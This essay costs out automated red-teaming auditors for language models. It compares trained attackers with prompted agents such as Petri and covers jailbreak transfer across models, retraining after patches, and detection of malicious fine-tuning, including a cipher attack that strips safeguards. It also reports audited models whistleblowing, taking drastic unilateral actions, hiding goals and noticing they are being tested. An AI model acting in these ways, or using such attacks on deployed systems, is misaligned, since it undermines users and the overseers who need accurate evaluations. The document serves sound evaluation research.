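A laboratory that looked only at results on the training target would have picked the repetitive auditor. That auditor had found one weakness, which Mistral shared and the other models did not. The varied auditor had some success against every model. Even against Llama 2 70B, 1,024 prompts yielded about 235 harmful responses, so each finding took 3.7 times as many prompts as on the training target. If prompts and responses cost a fraction of a cent, running the existing auditor for longer may well be cheaper than training a new one.

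An auditor's success against one target is a weak predictor of its success against another, and so is the target's size. The varied auditor did better against Llama 3 70B than against the 8B version. Closed models are not always harder either. When Lee and colleagues trained an auditor against Llama 2 7B, 65% of its prompts worked on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. This suggests that developers could save on API calls by training against an open model first, testing the result on the closed target, and paying for training against the closed target only if the auditor does badly.

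Lee and colleagues also found a way to adapt an auditor to a new target with little extra training. Their training has two stages. In the first, which took nearly 42 hours on one target, the auditor explores and the researchers save the prompts it tries. In the second, which took about two hours, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the best of these prompts. To adapt the auditor, they run the saved prompts on the new target, select the ones that work there, and repeat only the second stage. The adapted auditors did clearly better than the unadapted one on all five new targets.

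This is the auditing version of starting from a shared solution and improving it for each case. By these figures, training separately for ten targets would take about 436 hours, while training once and adapting nine times would take about 61, plus the time to run the saved prompts on each new target. The method can only choose among prompts the auditor tried against the original target, so if none of them works on a new target, there is nothing to fine-tune on.

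### Updates to the target

Even a developer that audits only its own model has a changing target, since it will release new versions and fix the problems the auditor finds. Several studies have measured how well existing attacks work when targets change. Most tested fixed prompts or published jailbreak methods, so they give only indirect evidence about trained auditors.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks while OpenAI was updating both models, sometimes without announcing it. Against GPT-3.5, every method lost effectiveness over time except PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting its prompt based on the target's replies. Results against GPT-4 were steadier. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 and found that handwritten prompts became less successful, while a method that wrote new prompts for each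 version kept a success rate above 80%. Both results suggest that specific prompts lose effectiveness faster than methods for finding new ones.

More recent work shows the same tendency over a wider range of models. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer models, most clearly within a family. But of the three Anthropic models in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest, Fable 5.1, was the least robust. The two kinds of attack used on all three models succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. A simple one-shot persuasion attack succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. An attack that failed on one version may therefore work on the next, which is a reason to keep old auditors and rerun them.

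A model may still have failures that an old test no longer finds. Huang and colleagues examined a fixed set of test conversations, published in February 2024, that checked whether models would wrongly admit to a mistake. Within a year, new models passed almost all of them. The fixed tests found no failures in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B, yet newly trained auditors got each model to fail in about half of conversations.

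The same thing can happen with a trained auditor after its target is patched. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the target after each round of auditor training to refuse the prompts found so far. They then reset the auditor to its original weights and trained it again on the patched target. They reset it because a trained auditor tends to keep exploiting the weaknesses it has already found.

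They compared the new auditor with one trained by the earlier method of Lee and colleagues on a target that never changed. They patched two copies of the target, each using one auditor's prompts, and attacked each copy with the other auditor's prompts. The earlier auditor succeeded on 0.07% of attempts against the copy patched with the new auditor's prompts, while the new auditor succeeded on 31.28% of attempts against the copy patched with the earlier auditor's prompts. So when an auditor finds almost nothing after a patch, the developer cannot tell from that result alone whether the target is also safe from other auditors.

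Repeated retraining took surprisingly little extra time in this experiment. Yun and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of attempts against the target, so they divided one training budget among several new auditors. The patches added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours, or roughly 6%. The variety of the prompts stopped increasing after about five rounds. However, the auditors trained against targets with at most about 7 billion parameters, and repeatedly patching a frontier model would cost far more.

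An auditor's prompts can remain useful after the auditor is out of date. Yun and colleagues used 1,024 prompts found on a 1.5B model to patch nine other models with up to 70B parameters. The patched models withstood 97% to 99% of attacks from the auditors in the study. One training run on a small target can therefore help protect many larger models, at least against the kinds of attack the study covered.

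How often an auditor needs retraining depends on how much the target changes and how much time has passed. Lee and colleagues' varied auditor lost only eight percentage points between two versions of Gemma, while Yun and colleagues' patches, which targeted the attacks directly, left the earlier auditor with almost no success. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured decline over time, though for a detector of jailbreak attempts, not an auditor. A detector trained on one month of data became less accurate over the following nine months, but slowly enough that regular retraining on its own labels kept it up to date. The paper considers retraining intervals from a week to two months.

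Retraining changes the cost formula. If a laboratory runs n audits over r versions of a target and retrains fully for each version, the total is

r × F + n × c

where F is the fixed cost and c the cost per audit. If it can adapt the auditor at a lower cost a, the total falls to F + (r − 1) × a + n × c. With a closed flagship model that changed every month, full retraining at Transluce's upper range of $5,000 to $10,000 would cost $60,000 to $120,000 a year in API calls alone. A laboratory can avoid much of this by first running the existing auditor on each new version and comparing it with a short run of fresh training. If the fresh auditor finds failures that the old one misses, the old one needs retraining.

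## What does an audit by a prompted frontier model cost?

A prompted auditing agent costs little to set up, so most of its cost recurs with each audit. In two studies that published their fees, a single audit by a frontier model cost between $0.40 and about $1. The full cost is higher because it includes repeated attempts, extra judges and the people who read the results.

### One audit in Petri

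Anthropic handed its auditing tool Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a few sentences that tell the auditor what to test and how. One example in *Core Concepts*, a page of Petri's earlier documentation, tests whether a model favors its own developer. The auditor poses as a user who wants help choosing an AI system from complicated benchmark tables, in which a competitor's system scores slightly, but not obviously, better than the developer's.

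The auditor invents everything else. It might write a system prompt that makes the target an office assistant, then play a purchasing manager who pastes in the tables. It can also give the target a fictional tool, such as one that looks up prices. When the target calls the tool, the auditor makes up a result and sends it back.

If the target correctly recommends the competitor, the auditor can roll the conversation back to before the tables and try again with a less visible difference between the scores. Petri keeps the abandoned branch in the transcript. The audit ends when the auditor has enough evidence or runs out of turns, some of which go to setting up the system prompt and tools.

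The judge then reads the transcript, including every abandoned branch, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, and writes a justification that cites particular messages. In this example the important dimension would be self-serving bias, but the judge might also flag a benchmark result that the target made up.

Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, its tool for studying one chosen behavior in depth. Bloom works in four stages:

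1. Understanding: a model reads a description of the behavior, and any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. Ideation: it writes scenarios that could bring the behavior out.
3. Rollout: an auditor plays out each scenario with the target.
4. Judgment: a judge scores how strongly the behavior appears in each transcript.

According to Meridian Labs' *Evaluation*, the version that runs through Petri allows 15 turns by default, half Petri's own default, and leaves rollback off. The judge also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the target recognized it as a test. A lab can reuse the scenarios on other targets, so the first two stages are a small fixed cost.

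### The token bill

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the auditor has to reread the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds s tokens, the auditor reads s tokens at the first turn, 2s at the second and Ts at turn T. The total is

s + 2s + … + Ts = sT(T + 1)/2

A conversation with 30 turns of 1,000 tokens is 30,000 tokens long, but the auditor reads 465,000 tokens in total. At $5 per million tokens, that costs $2.33.

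Prompt caching makes the rereading much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the text so far and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the May 2026 prices per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7: $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 to store input for five minutes, $0.50 to reread it from storage and $25 for output.

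In the 30-turn example, the auditor stores 30,000 tokens once, for $0.19, and rereads 435,000 tokens from storage, for $0.22. The total is $0.41 instead of $2.33. The table shows the auditor's input cost for audits of different lengths.

| Turns | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 120,000 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| 30 | 465,000 | $2.33 | $0.41 |
| 60 | 1,830,000 | $9.15 | $1.26 |

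Doubling an audit from 30 to 60 turns almost quadruples its cost without caching and triples it with caching, so long audits are expensive even if every turn is short. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the turn limit and compaction as Petri's two main cost controls. Compaction replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version, which loses some detail.

The auditor's output adds to the cost. If the auditor writes 500 of the 1,000 tokens in each turn, its output costs $0.38, almost as much as its cached input. A reasoning model that uses 2,000 tokens per turn for thinking and writing would cost $1.50 in output alone.

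Because prices change often, it helps to express the bill in terms of the base input price. At the price ratios above, the auditor's total cost is

p × (1.25 × sT + 0.1 × sT(T − 1)/2 + 5 × wT)

where p is the price of one ordinary input token and w is the number of tokens the auditor writes per turn. For the 30-turn example with w = 500, this comes to 156,000 × p. An audit therefore costs $0.78 with a model priced at $5 per million input tokens, $0.47 at $3 and $1.56 at $10, provided that the provider keeps the same ratios.

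The target and the judge add to this cost. The target also rereads its conversation but never sees the auditor's private reasoning, so at the same price per token it should cost no more than the auditor. The judge reads the transcript only once. Suppose it reads 30,000 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens of scores and justifications. With all three roles at Opus 4.7's prices, a run of 170 seeds, roughly the number Petri includes, would cost about $300 with caching and nearly $1,000 without.

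| Role | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | $0.78 | $2.70 |
| Target (upper estimate) | $0.78 | $2.70 |
| Judge | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| One audit | $1.84 | $5.68 |
| 170 audits | $312 | $965 |

Meridian Labs gives no price for a full default run, but says it is "a non-trivial API spend" and typically takes a few hours. The estimate depends heavily on turn length. An auditor that pastes in long documents could easily add 3,000 tokens per turn, which would triple the cost of its input. Running each seed five times, which Petri supports for more reliable scores, would bring the cached total to about $1,560.

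Petri's "cache" setting, which is off by default, stores complete responses so that identical requests don't have to run again. This saves money when somebody repeats an interrupted run, but unlike prompt caching, it doesn't reduce the cost of rereading within an audit.

### Two measured prices

The first measured price comes from an audit that looks for sabotaged models. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards, even with training data that looks harmless. In one attack, the customer teaches the model a cipher, and the model answers harmful requests only when they are written in that cipher.

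In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to audit fine-tuning jobs, giving it the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor could view training examples one at a time and question both models, then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. An average audit took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost.

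For that dollar, the auditor caught 20.3% of harmful jobs at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught the cipher attack, for example, by reading three training examples, working out the cipher and sending both models an encoded question. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

More tools raised the detection rate to as much as 56.2%, at a higher cost that Egler and colleagues do not state. These tools let the auditor run code, get a summary of the whole dataset, and adapt a standard set of harmful questions to the suspected attack. The detection rates are imprecise because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single audit. At that rate, an auditor with every tool except the one for running code detected only 4.2% of attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two sets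 of tools were almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%. One or two high scores for harmless models probably account for most of the difference at 1%.

If the problem is rare, each discovery can cost far more than each audit. Suppose a company audits 1,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are harmful. At $1 each, the audits cost $1,000 and catch about two of the ten, or one per $500. They also flag about ten harmless jobs, which somebody has to investigate.

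The second price is for an agent that audits a benchmark instead of a model. Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 check whether benchmark tasks were fair. An unfair task might require a program to sort some records but have a test that accepts only one particular order. They measured the cost of ten audits from each of six benchmarks. The average cost per task ranged from $0.40 for a set of questions with images to $0.80 for tasks that involve operating a computer, and the overall average was about $0.60.

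These audits were short, with roughly 6 to 15 turns on the benchmarks for which Wang and colleagues give a count, but the agent reread between 100,000 and 600,000 cached tokens in each one. That is more than the formula gives for 15 turns of 1,000 tokens, because an agent may start with long instructions and open large files. Rereading instructions of K tokens adds K × T to the total. The rereading cost $0.05 to $0.30 per audit at the cached price, and would have cost $0.50 to $3 at the ordinary price.

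The benchmark auditor was fairly accurate. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major problems it had reported, and at least partly confirmed 91%. When it could also read records of AI agents attempting the tasks, reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25. In an earlier test with the older Opus 4.6 and access to such records, it found 14 of 21 problems that a benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix.

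Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks, which would cost about $20,600 at the average price. The auditor reported major problems in 8,819 of them, or one for every $2.33. If 73% of these reports are correct, each correct one would cost about $3.20. That is far less than $500 per harmful fine-tuning job, although a single audit costs about the same in both cases. Faulty benchmark tasks are common, and the evidence is in files the auditor can read, whereas the fine-tuning auditor was looking for something rare that somebody had deliberately hidden.

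### Paying for more attempts

A laboratory can raise the success rate by running several audits of the same target and combining the results. Anthropic's investigator agent of July 2025 found a model's hidden goal in 13% of single runs and 42% of combined ones. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which show what a model is representing internally. Anthropic found that the last two were key to success. An ordinary API provides neither, so an outsider with only that access could not run this audit.

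Anthropic pooled the runs because a single agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. The agent that combined the findings started with ten reports, according to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on the Anthropic study, and each run took three to eight hours.

Anthropic did not publish the price of a run, so costs here are multiples of that price, c. Single runs succeed once in 7.7 attempts on average, so each success costs 7.7c. If combining the reports from ten runs costs about as much as one more run, a pooled audit costs 11c. It succeeds 42% of the time, so each success costs 26c, more than three times as much as with single runs.

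Ten separate runs would also be more likely to produce the right answer at least once. If each run has a 13% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%. The pooled audit does worse because it must give a single answer, and it often picks a wrong one or misses the right one.

The advantage of pooling is that people have less to check. Let h be the cost of having a person check one report. With single runs, each success costs

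(c + h)/0.13 = 7.7c + 7.7h

and with pooling it costs

(11c + h)/0.42 = 26.2c + 2.4h

Pooling is cheaper if h is more than about 3.5 times c. If a run costs $10 and the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, pooling is cheaper when checking a report takes more than about 21 minutes. Checking a claim about a model's hidden goal could well take longer, since the reviewer may have to run new experiments.

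Egler and colleagues used the same design, with ten audits and a lead auditor that could read their transcripts and investigate further. With the same tools as the $1 audit, this design raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 50.7%. The cost must have risen to at least $10 per job, more than 8% of the price of the average fine-tune. In the example with 1,000 jobs, the company would spend at least $10,000 to catch about five harmful ones, or $2,000 each instead of $500.

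In this case, running ten audits and acting on any alarm would flag too many harmless jobs. If each audit had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless job, ten audits would flag almost 10% of them, or about 95 of the 990. The lead auditor kept false alarms at 1%. Even with no false alarms, it caught 49.4% of harmful jobs, whereas a single audit caught 5.6%. A company that needs to avoid accusing innocent customers might reasonably pay ten times as much for that improvement.

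In both experiments, the success rate was about two and a half to three times as high, at about eleven times the cost. The investigator's results may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same exercise.

### Judges and realism checks

Judging accounts for only 15% of the cost in the estimate above, where one judge reads each transcript once, but its share rises when more judges are used. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran all 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each transcript. This produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per target. At the prices assumed above, that would cost about $860 per target, of which judging would account for 35%.

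Using a cheaper judge is still risky. Meridian Labs recommends the strongest model available, because weaker judges' scores can vary so much that they hide real differences between targets. It also says a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. Some audits fail, for example because the auditor gets stuck in a loop. The judge scores transcripts for such failures so that users can discard or rerun them. If one audit in ten fails, each usable audit costs 11% more.

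Realism checks can add to the cost of an audit. If a scenario looks like a test, the target may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the audit misleading. Petri can have a model check each of the auditor's actions for realism before the target sees it, and the auditor must rewrite any that look implausible. This check is off by default and uses the same model as the auditor unless the user chooses another. If the checking model rereads the full conversation each time, it adds about $0.41 to the 30-turn example, plus the cost of the rewrites.

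Anthropic compared this check with rewriting the seeds by hand. On Claude models, the median reduction in how often the target mentioned being tested was 37.2% with the check, 21.7% with the rewritten seeds and 47.3% with both. Rewriting the seeds takes staff time once, whereas the check costs money in every audit, so rewriting may be better value for a laboratory that runs very many audits. These figures count only cases in which the target wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic had no concrete evidence on how much either method reduces unspoken suspicion.

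Greater realism can also reduce findings. The more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity to misbehave among ordinary material, and some targets did not notice it. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. A laboratory would need more audits to see the same number of such actions, and a low score could simply mean that the target did not notice the opportunity.

### Human reading

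Having people read the transcripts can easily cost more than running the models. Anthropic's red-teaming agent of July 2025, a forerunner of Petri, found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. But Anthropic notes that it did so by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then has to review. The agent made two attempts at each of 255 seeds, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 resulting conversations.

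Running 510 conversations at $1.84 each would cost about $940. Having a reviewer skim the 60 selected transcripts for ten minutes each, at $100 an hour, would cost $1,000. But a 30,000-token transcript has more than 20,000 words and takes about an hour and a half to read in full. Reading all 60 in full would cost about $9,000, nearly ten times as much as running the models.

The judge's summaries and citations let a reviewer go straight to the relevant messages, which reduces this work but does not remove it. Anthropic says it has got the most value from Petri by combining the scores with careful reading. In one of its experiments, models tried to report their employer for dumping clean water into the ocean. A reviewer who saw only a high score for whistleblowing would not have known that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless.

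### Low setup costs

These recurring costs pay for a tool that needs almost no preparation. To build a test by hand, a researcher has to create the tools, emails and documents given to the target, run the models, read the transcripts and combine the results. With Petri, the researcher writes a paragraph and the auditor generates the rest. Anthropic says testing a new idea takes "only minutes" of hands-on effort. At that rate, a researcher could try ten ideas in a day for less than $20 in model fees and pursue only the promising ones.

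A seed that a laboratory will use many times deserves more work. Anthropic's researchers start from a long list of ideas, discard any that seem redundant or unclear, try the drafts on a few models, and revise them after reading the transcripts. They include older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a seed can bring out the behavior at all. Anthropic has also filled a library by hand with real system prompts, tools and code that the auditor can use to make its scenarios more convincing.

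If such a seed took three hours to write and test, it would cost $300 at $100 an hour, and the 70 seeds that Anthropic added in January 2026 would have cost $21,000. At that rate, prompting has a substantial fixed cost too, almost all of it staff time. But the seeds are plain text, so they work with any auditor and any target. A laboratory can keep every seed when it switches to a better auditor model, and Petri's users do not have to pay for the 170 or so seeds that come with the tool.

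## How many audits does it take before training pays for itself?

A trained auditor pays for itself once the savings on individual audits add up to the cost of training. Let F again be the fixed cost of training, and let c_t and c_p be the costs per audit with the trained and the prompted auditor. The totals for n audits, F + n × c_t and n × c_p, are equal at the break-even number

n* = F/(c_p − c_t)

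Training is cheaper above n* audits. If both approaches need some of the same preparation, such as writing seeds, F is only the extra cost of training.

### Two worked cases

An average audit by Egler and colleagues cost $1, so we set c_p to $1. We set c_t to $0.05, which buys about 25 rollouts at the prices Burzyński and colleagues paid for evaluation. If training costs $70, as one of their single-behavior runs did, n* is 70/(1 − 0.05), or about 74 audits. If it costs $10,000, the most Transluce spent on API calls for one flagship target, n* is about 10,500.

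These cases are only illustrations, because 25 single prompts are not equivalent to one multi-turn audit. For $1, a prompted agent investigates whether anything is wrong with a model, whereas the five-cent figure covers a trained auditor trying 25 prompts for a behavior somebody has already described. The formula gives a meaningful answer only when both methods would do the same job.

The exact value of c_t has little effect on n* here. The five-cent figure excludes the cost of writing the prompts, but raising it to eight cents increases the first n* only from 74 to 77. When c_t is much smaller than c_p, n* is roughly F/c_p, the number of prompted audits that the training budget would buy.

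An auditor trained on one behavior can test for only that behavior. To use it for 74 audits, a laboratory would have to repeat the same test, for example on 74 versions of a model saved during its training.

The same calculation applies in other fields. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) compares a fine-tuned local model with GPT-4o for reading radiology reports. Setting up the local model cost about $6, of which $4.88 paid for labeling examples. It saved about 0.22 cents per report, so it would break even after 2,700 reports, or 900 a year for three years. Against GPT-4o's half-price batch service, the break-even number more than doubles, to 1,900 a year, because halving c_p cuts the difference between c_p and c_t by more than half. The $6 excludes the researchers' 20 experimental runs.

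In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), training on 4,000 labeled examples takes 17 seconds on one GPU, so F is almost entirely the cost of the labels. The fine-tuned model is cheaper than a commercial API if its labels cost less than the API calls it replaces, but it needs 11,274 labels to become more accurate than the API. A laboratory choosing an auditor also has to check both cost and accuracy, because a cheap auditor that misses most of the behaviors may not be worth its price, however many audits it runs.

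### Cost per finding

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines price and quality by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success, so the result is infinite if that probability is zero. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a success costs $4 on average.

Let q_t and q_p be the shares of audits in which the trained and the prompted auditor find what they are looking for. The cost per finding is

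(F/n + c_t)/q_t with training, and c_p/q_p with prompting.

Setting these equal, and writing r for q_t/q_p, gives

n* = F/(r × c_p − c_t)

where n* counts the trained auditor's audits. If the trained auditor succeeds half as often, r is 0.5, and the two cases rise from 74 and 10,500 audits to 156 and about 22,200. At one-tenth as often, they rise to 1,400 and 200,000. At one-twentieth, r × c_p is exactly five cents, the same as c_t, so no volume makes training pay at these prices. Even free training would only match the cost of prompting.

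A higher success rate can matter more than using fewer tokens per task. *S1-Evo* (2026) describes an attack that builds a library of experience and then uses it to write each new attack in one pass. Building the library changes no weights, but like training it takes a fixed amount of compute up front. Averaged over four benchmarks, the attack uses 687 tokens per task, or 1,091 with a share of the tokens used to build the library. A method that starts afresh on each task uses 1,195. With the library included, the attack uses only 9% fewer tokens per task, but it succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 28% for the other method. Dividing tokens by success rates gives about 1,500 tokens per success for the attack with the library and 4,300 for the other method.

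The break-even point also depends on whether we measure tokens per attempt or per success. Building a library takes about 85,000 tokens on average. Using it would save that many tokens after 167 tasks when measured per attempt, but after only 35 when measured per success. These figures include only the attacker's tokens, not the target's or the judge's.

The more economical choice can also depend on how hard the problem is. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of a correct answer when a person can step in wherever that is cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 costs about 400 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. For problems from a difficult mathematics competition, a correct answer costs $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with Llama. The value of n* will therefore probably differ between easy and hard behaviors.

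### The last findings cost the most

A single success rate also hides differences among behaviors. Suppose half the behaviors are easy, with a 90% chance of being found per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. One attempt at each finds half of them, which is two attempts per finding. Nine-tenths of the remaining behaviors are hard, so a second attempt at each raises the total found only to 59%, and the average rises to 2.54 attempts per finding. If every behavior had a 50% chance, the average would stay at two.

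*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) proves that retrying raises the average cost per success whenever tasks differ in difficulty and attempts are independent and cost the same. In recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 software tasks, allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. Each task completed only because of the fourth attempt cost about $10.14, far more than that average.

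The misconception test by Li and colleagues shows a similar pattern. With 25 prompts per misconception and a success rate of 85%, each finding took at most 29 prompts. Tripling the number of prompts raised the rate only to 93%. If the laboratory stopped testing for each misconception once it was found, it would use the additional 50 prompts only on the remaining 15%, and each further finding would take up to 94 prompts. At 0.2 cents per rollout, each further finding would cost up to about 19 cents, compared with at most six cents for the earlier ones.

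Nineteen cents is still cheap next to a $1 audit, so more sampling would be worthwhile here. In general, continuing with the trained auditor makes sense only while its next finding costs less than a prompted auditor's. The average cost doesn't show when this stops being true, so a laboratory needs to record how many new findings each additional batch of prompts produces.

### New target versions and more behaviors

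Suppose a laboratory has to retrain its auditor for each of R versions of a target. It then pays for training R times, and the total number of audits needed to break even is

n* = R × F/(c_p − c_t)

With 12 versions a year, the break-even points in the two cases rise to 885 and about 126,000 audits a year. The number needed per version stays the same, so frequent updates make training costs hardest to recover when each version gets only a few audits.

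Adapting the auditor instead of retraining it would lower these numbers, but *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often work poorly on other targets. According to the paper, training one can take around 10,000 queries to the target, which costs more than $100 for GPT-5. At $100 per version, it would take 106 audits to recover the cost of these queries alone.

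A laboratory can also save the results of a search as text or code, without training any weights. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that develops attack strategies for $116 in API fees, after which testing another target costs $1 to $3. Testing 12 targets would therefore cost at most about $150, compared with $840 for 12 training runs at $70 each. The comparison is rough because the two methods look for different behaviors, and old strategies may fail on new versions. Still, the right baseline for a trained auditor may be a prompted system that reuses its earlier work. Such a system has a lower c_p, which makes training harder to justify.

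Training one auditor on many behaviors has the opposite effect. If one run serves B behaviors, the number of audits needed for each is

m* = F/(B × (c_p − c_t))

The $200 multi-behavior run by Burzyński and colleagues covered 47 behaviors, so it would break even at five audits of each. Testing every behavior once would cost about $202 with the trained auditor and $47 with a prompted one at $1 per audit. After five rounds, the totals would be about $212 and $235. If each behavior had its own $70 training run instead, it would take 74 audits of each to break even.

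Sharing one auditor across behaviors also tends to lower its success rate on behaviors unlike those in training. If the shared auditor succeeded half as often as the prompted one, it would need ten audits of each behavior instead of five. In this example, sharing would still be far cheaper than training a separate auditor for each behavior, but only for behaviors where the shared auditor has a reasonable chance of success.

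### The floor set by the target and the judge

Both kinds of auditor need responses from the target and scores from the judge, so those costs set a floor under the price of an audit. Write the cost of an audit as a + k × g, where a is what the auditor itself costs, k is the number of attempts, and g is the cost of one response and its score. If both auditors make the same number of similar attempts, k × g cancels out of c_p − c_t, leaving

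n* = F/(a_p − a_t)

where a_p and a_t are the prompted and the trained auditor's own costs. Even a free trained auditor can save no more than a_p.

In the earlier estimate for a 30-turn Petri audit, the auditor accounts for $0.78 of the $1.84 total. Even a free auditor would cut the bill by only 42%, and at that saving a $70 training run would take 90 audits to pay for itself. If the target's responses cost ten times as much, the saving would still be $0.78 but only 9% of the bill.

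The possible saving is smaller still when the prompted auditor is already cheap. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a cost of 6.7 cents per attack for a system whose attacker is Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The attacker accounts for two cents of that, and the target for the rest. A trained attacker could therefore save at most two cents per attack, so it would take at least 3,500 attacks to recover $70 and half a million to recover $10,000. In AutoRISE, three judges score every response and account for 54% to 72% of the spending. Generating prompts costs so little that a cheaper generator would hardly change the total.

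An expensive target also raises F, because the auditor needs responses during training. At $100 for ten thousand queries, or one cent per response, the 25,600 responses in a curriculum run would cost $256 instead of $35, and the whole run would cost about $289 instead of $68. Each later audit of 25 prompts would cost about 28 cents. If a prompted audit still cost $1, n* would be about 400 instead of 74.

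The floor matters even more when the success rates differ. With r again as the ratio of success rates, the denominator in n* becomes

r × a_p − a_t − (1 − r) × k × g

The last term is the money the less successful auditor wastes on responses and scores. In the Petri example, k × g is $1.06. Even if the trained auditor cost nothing to run, it would have to succeed at least 58% as often as the prompted one for training to pay for itself. With the five-cent audits above, the threshold was only 5%. A trained auditor must therefore be nearly as good as the prompted one if it needs equally long conversations, but it can miss much more and still pay for itself if it needs only a few short prompts.

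### Trading training against inference

Developers can often get the same performance by using more computation either to train a model or to run the trained model (inference). The choice between training an auditor and prompting one is an example of this tradeoff.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between computation during training and during play, using the board game Hex and AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Each tenfold increase in training computation let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had thought of computation during play as much cheaper than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests this is because a search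 during play has to solve only one case, while training has to prepare for all of them. Training an auditor likewise reduces the computation needed for each audit, down to a minimum of one prompt, one response and one score, which costs about 0.2 cents at the prices above.

How well extra inference can replace training depends heavily on how easy the results are to check. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques, including repeated sampling, which means making many attempts and keeping the best. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates. When results are easy to check, repeated sampling can cut training computation by up to a factor of 1,000, but this takes a million times as much inference. When they are hard to check, it can cut training computation by only a factor of about ten, with 28 times as much inference.

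*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model. Extra attempts are a better use of computation than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Training should therefore be most worthwhile for behaviors that are very hard to elicit from the target. For behaviors that are easy to elicit, a lab with a reliable judge may do just as well by giving an untrained auditor more attempts.

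The trade between training and inference also makes F partly a choice. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training allows ten times less inference for the same performance, the total falls from 101 units to 20. At that exchange rate, the total is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts. More generally, if increasing training by a factor of 10^β reduces inference by a factor of 10^α, the total is lowest when training's share is α/(α + β). At Jones's exchange rate, that share is 54%.

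More recent data give a similar result. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a model trained with one-tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. In the main example, however, the token counts differ by only about 14 times (1.6 million against 111,300). These two ratios would put the best share for training at 54% to 58%.

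If an auditor costs $70 to train and five cents per audit to run, the total running cost equals the training cost after 1,400 audits. A laboratory that expects to run many more audits should consider training longer if this would reduce the number of attempts per audit, since almost all of the five cents goes to the target and the judge. Epoch AI warns that trading training spending against running spending works only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten.

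*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) applies the same reasoning to model size. According to the paper, training a smaller model for longer lowers the total cost after enough requests, because each request costs less. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend this to repeated sampling in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. For a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. They found the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule recommends.

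This result is weaker evidence for small auditors than it might seem, because Roberts and colleagues count only the computation of the model that makes the attempts. In auditing, each attempt also needs a response and a score, so halving the auditor's size doubles the number of attempts only if the response and score take almost no computation.

### When the number of audits is unknown

These calculations require a forecast of future use, and *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) identifies this requirement as a weakness of earlier formulas. A lab may not know how many audits it will run before its auditor becomes obsolete.

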